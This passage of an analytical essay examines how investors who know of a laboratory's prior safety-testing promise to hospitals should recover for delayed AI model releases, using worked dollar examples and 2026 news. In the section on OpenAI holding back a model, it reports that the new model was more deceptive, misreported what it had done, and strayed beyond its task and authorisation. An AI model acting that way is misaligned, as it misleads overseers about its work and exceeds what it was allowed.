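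A promise that binds in full would let the investor refuse to give way to the hospitals, and perhaps ask a court in July to order a September release. It could also be worth more if the laboratory runs short of money. Suppose the laboratory compromises and releases the model on 15 October, about halfway between the two dates. The investor loses $10 million and the hospitals lose $20 million, but the laboratory has only $24 million to pay them. If the claims rank equally, the investor gets $8 million and the hospitals get $16 million. If the investor's claim ranks behind theirs, the hospitals get their $20 million and the investor gets $4 million. American bankruptcy law would probably produce the second result whatever the investor knew, because it ranks claims for damages over the purchase of shares behind the claims of ordinary creditors.

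An investor who expected the laboratory to negotiate with the hospitals did nothing wrong by accepting the date, and should recover the full $20 million if the laboratory never asked them. An investor who knew that the laboratory meant to ignore the hospitals should recover less. That investor's fault is a poor reason to let the laboratory profit from making two incompatible promises, but the laboratory makes no profit on the date if it has to return the $12 million. The other $8 million is what the investor hoped to gain from a breach it expected, and there seems to be little reason for the laboratory to owe it that gain.

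Returning the price of the date also means that a court would not have to find out whether a doubtful investor wanted protection or was taking a chance. A one-in-four chance of gaining $20 million is worth about $5 million. A promise that the laboratory will pay for any delay is worth about $20 million, because the investor then ends up with $130 million either way. An investor who wanted protection would therefore have paid much more for the date than one who was taking a chance, and would get much more back. If nobody had bought a stake without a date, though, the court would have to estimate the date's price, which could be difficult.

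Because the investor owns part of the laboratory, it bears part of the cost of any payment it receives from the laboratory. If it holds 10 per cent of the shares, a payment of $20 million lowers the value of its stake by about $2 million, and the other shareholders bear the remaining $18 million. (The other figures here ignore this effect.) Those shareholders include the investors who paid $88 million and never asked for a date, which is another reason not to be too generous to the investor who did.

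A refund of the whole $100 million is harder to justify. The investor would have to return its stake, which is worth $110 million in December, so it would want a refund only if the shares had fallen. If a general slump in AI shares had cut the stake to $70 million, cancelling the purchase would be worth $30 million to the investor, for reasons that have little to do with the release date. An informed investor should not be able to use a promise it had reason to doubt as insurance against the market. It should, however, be able to cancel the purchase and recover everything it paid if the laboratory had committed fraud, for example by showing it a forged letter in which the hospitals accepted three months of testing. The investor would then have known about the earlier promise but not that it still stood.

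### If the laboratory releases early

One of the investors who paid $88 million may also have read the hospitals' contract. If the model comes out on 1 September, its stake rises to $130 million like everyone else's. It owes the hospitals nothing, because it neither asked for a release date nor made its investment conditional on one. But it gains more from the breach than the investor who paid $12 million for the September date and gained $20 million from it. A rule that made informed investors hand over their gains from a breach would therefore fall hardest on those who had done least to cause it.

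The investor who demanded a September release is in a worse position. An English court would probably hold it liable, along with the laboratory, for the hospitals' $40 million loss, while a court that followed the American draft closely probably would not. If both are liable, it seems reasonable to divide the loss by first making each give up what it gained. The investor gained $8 million after paying for the date. The laboratory gained $27 million, made up of the investor's $12 million and the extra $15 million we assumed it would earn by releasing in September. These gains cover $35 million of the loss. The laboratory should probably pay the remaining $5 million too, since it made both promises.

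The hospitals can collect all $40 million from the investor without waiting for this argument to end, leaving the investor to pursue the laboratory for the rest. Until it succeeds, the investor is $32 million worse off than if it had bought a stake without a date and the laboratory had waited. If the laboratory is insolvent, the investor may recover nothing from it and will also have a worthless stake.

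### Three things an investor might demand

An investor unhappy about a delay may want the laboratory to release the model at once and break its promise to the hospitals. It may instead accept the delay but want compensation. Or it may ask only that the managers run the testing competently and tell investors the truth about it.

An informed investor's knowledge of the hospitals' contract weakens its demand for release more than it weakens its other claims. The investor can't say that the contract took it by surprise, and each time it presses for release in September, it gives the hospitals more evidence that it intended a breach.

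A demand for compensation is stronger, especially if the investor bargained for it openly. Suppose the contract says that the laboratory will pay $20 million if the model is not out by 1 September. The laboratory can pay this and still give the hospitals their six months, so the two promises don't conflict. But a delay payment of more than $25 million would make it cheaper for the laboratory to break its promise to the hospitals than to keep it, because early release would earn it an extra $15 million and cost it $40 million in damages. An investor who asks for $30 million when a delay would cost it only $20 million is in effect giving the laboratory a financial incentive to break that promise, while appearing to ask for compensation.

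An investor who knew about the promise to the hospitals can still demand competent management. Accepting six months of testing does not mean accepting eight. If the managers forget to give the testers access for two months, the release slips to February and the stake is worth only $104 million. The last $6 million of the loss was not caused by the promise to the hospitals. The investor may still find it hard to recover, because shareholders usually have to bring such complaints on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company, and courts are reluctant to punish ordinary business mistakes. But these obstacles apply equally to shareholders who knew nothing about the testing.

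Investors also depend on companies for facts they cannot check. *20 Milliarden Dollar weniger?* (2026), a German market report, describes a fall in AI shares in October after OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, well below the $68 billion in earlier reports. The lower figure does not show that anyone had lied, but the fall in shares shows how much can depend on one number. Test results may matter just as much. If the laboratory tells investors in August that the testers have found nothing, when in fact they have found a serious fault, it deceives investors who read the hospitals' contract as badly as those who did not.

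Knowing about the laboratory's promise to run tests can even help an investor. Some people may buy a stake because they think the testing makes a disaster less likely. If the laboratory secretly stops the tests after three months while still advertising six, these investors can complain that they relied on the promise, which an investor who never read it can't do.

### OpenAI holds back a model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. It cancelled the October release on 28 September. In testing, the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on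 staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation.

OpenAI intended to make its next models safer instead of releasing this one, as Stanciuc reports. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, also treats the release as scrapped, although Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, describes the decision as a delay. An investor who had been counting on this model would therefore have been worse off than the investor in the invented case, who at least gets a release in December.

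Neither Stanciuc nor Beaumont mentions an investor who objected. Investors had reacted more clearly two weeks earlier, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, reported at the same time that OpenAI would delay its own public offering. The following Monday, 14 September, shares in Japan's SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell by as much as 13 per cent.

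SoftBank nevertheless kept raising money for OpenAI. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from that day that about 20 banks had committed to lend SoftBank $11.87 billion for its investment, more than the $10 billion it had asked for. SoftBank had signed the loan the week before, so it was not responding to the calls for a slowdown. But TechSpot reported that OpenAI had already announced in August that it was slowing down, and had delayed an earlier Astra release because of the model's "critical" cybersecurity capabilities. SoftBank and its banks therefore had some warning that safety work could delay a product. That does not mean they accepted every later delay, and SoftBank may already have been bound to invest the money.

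An investor would need a promise of the October release to claim compensation for losing it, and a company's launch plan is not normally a promise to its shareholders. SoftBank's shares had also fallen 13 per cent in June, on reports that OpenAI might postpone its public offering because technology stocks were volatile. IANS's *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay* (2026) attributes the fall to concern about when SoftBank would see a return. Delays for ordinary commercial reasons can evidently hurt investors as much as delays for safety, and a shareholder who was promised no date has no better claim when the reason is safety.

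It is also unclear whether OpenAI was keeping a promise to anyone. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI pledged not to deploy models with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently minimised the risks. But Jain spoke of the company's own bar for safety and alignment, and a company might hold back a deceptive model without having pledged anything. If OpenAI was only exercising its judgement, there were no conflicting promises, and what investors knew about its pledges doesn't affect what they can claim.

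### What different investors bargained for

A lead investor that negotiates a launch date is the clearest example of an informed second promisee. It can often learn what the company has promised other people, as Microsoft's years of contact with OpenAI showed in Musk's lawsuit. It can also pay less, ask for compensation or walk away. All the calculations for the investor who paid $100 million apply to it.

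A passive shareholder that paid $88 million has no release date to enforce. A December release leaves it with a stake worth $110 million. It has no claim to the other $20 million, so whether it knew about the hospitals makes no difference. It can still demand honest accounts and competent testing.

A lower price may already have compensated later buyers of shares for the risk of a delay. Suppose traders think a September release is as likely as a December one, and a stake of this size therefore sells for $120 million. A buyer gains $10 million if the model comes out in September and loses $10 million if it does not. If the laboratory had to compensate the buyer for a December release, the buyer would keep any gain and recover any loss. This argument holds even if traders misjudge the odds. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, thought it unclear how the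 two companies' pledges to slow down would affect their public offerings. A buyer who guesses wrong about such things has made a bad investment, and has a complaint only if the company misled it.

A buyer might instead acquire the lead investor's whole contract, including the promise of a September release. If the lead investor had never heard of the hospitals, the shelter rule suggests that an informed buyer should get the same full claim. But if the lead investor knew that the laboratory would ignore the hospitals, its claim is worth about $12 million, and selling it to an uninformed buyer should not raise its value to $20 million. Otherwise every informed investor would look for an uninformed buyer.

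Suppliers of computing power usually have a different kind of contract. Suppose the laboratory has agreed to rent $30 million of computing from September to November to run the new model. It must pay even if it has no model to run, and it can do so without shortening the testing. The supplier is therefore not a second promisee in the sense used here, even if it has read the hospitals' contract. If another customer rents the unused computing for $22 million, the supplier has lost $8 million and can claim all of it. The supplier's position would be closer to the lead investor's if it had agreed to take a share of the model's revenue in return for a promise of a September launch.

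The more serious risk for suppliers is that AI companies will order less in future, and a supplier has no claim to orders that nobody has placed. On 14 September, when SoftBank's shares fell, an index of American semiconductor companies dropped almost 6 per cent, while Alphabet rose nearly 2 per cent and Microsoft 1.6 per cent. In Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, the analyst Gil Luria explains that a slowdown would let the big cloud companies stop building data centres and collect the returns on the ones they have. Chipmakers would lose sales. Roytburg adds that rising oil prices and interest rates were also worrying investors that day, so the prospect of a slowdown was probably not the only cause of these price moves.

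### Objections to giving informed investors less

Paying for safety tests doesn't entitle an investor to cut them short, even if the laboratory might have closed in July without the $100 million and left the hospitals with no further testing. Investors deserve a return for taking that risk, but they get it through their shares, and this investor has made $10 million even with a December release. If the laboratory really would have closed, the hospitals had a good reason to accept three months of testing in exchange for a rescue, and the investor could have asked them to.

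Owens's view that the promisor is responsible for the mess suggests another objection, that the laboratory should perhaps bear the whole cost of the conflict because it made both promises. This is a good reason for the laboratory to return the $12 million and to pay most of the hospitals' loss if it releases early. It is a weaker reason to pay the investor a further $8 million in lost profit, because the laboratory could not have bound itself to September without someone to accept the promise, and this investor accepted knowing that it would conflict with the earlier one.

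Shareholders generally have no right to any particular business decision. For most of them, this fully answers the worry that a discount would be unfair, because they have no claim to a release date that could be discounted. But it doesn't help an investor who demands compensation for a missed date, because that investor's case rests entirely on the laboratory having promised a particular course.

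The right to revise pledges is a harder case. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An investor who had read this might reasonably have hoped for a quicker release. But OpenAI also promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. These terms may let OpenAI revise the policy because of a rival's release, but not because an investor offers money.

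Revisions can also make a policy stricter. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI came to consider its original framework, which it wrote largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it will keep developing its approach, including where its practices exceed what the law requires. In a policy statement, it also says it will advocate common standards for when AI development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". An investor who relies on OpenAI's freedom to loosen its pledges has to accept that it is equally free to tighten them, so knowing about the right to revise gives the investor less reason to count on a date.

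Small shareholders can fairly object that they have no influence individually, though together they may have some. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might judge a listed Anthropic slow and too safe, and angry investors could make its earnings calls unpleasant. But selling shares or complaining about slow products is not the same as asking a company to break a promise, and no court could sensibly divide the hospitals' $40 million among thousands of sellers. The objection is therefore a good defence to liability, but it has no bearing on the size of an investor's own claim. Someone who invested $10,000 in return for a September date would have influenced nobody, yet what they knew about the hospitals would still affect what they could recover.

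The most troubling objection is that a discount rewards investors who avoid learning about earlier promises. If an informed investor recovers $12 million and an uninformed one recovers $20 million, an investor gains $8 million by not reading the hospitals' contract, and also avoids having to pay the hospitals $40 million. Treating deliberate avoidance as knowledge removes much of this reward, but only if the laboratory or the hospitals can prove that the avoidance was deliberate. If the laboratory has published the promise, a court could ease that burden by presuming that anyone investing $100 million has read it, unless the investor shows otherwise.

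Ignorance also has costs that partly offset the reward. An investor who thinks September is certain may pay nearly $20 million extra for a date that better-informed people would buy for $12 million, and it will lose that money if the laboratory can't pay damages. An investor who reads the contract can ask the hospitals what they would accept for an early release and learn that they want at least $40 million, more than the $35 million that early release is worth to the investor and the laboratory together. It could then buy the stake for $88 million and leave the date unchanged.
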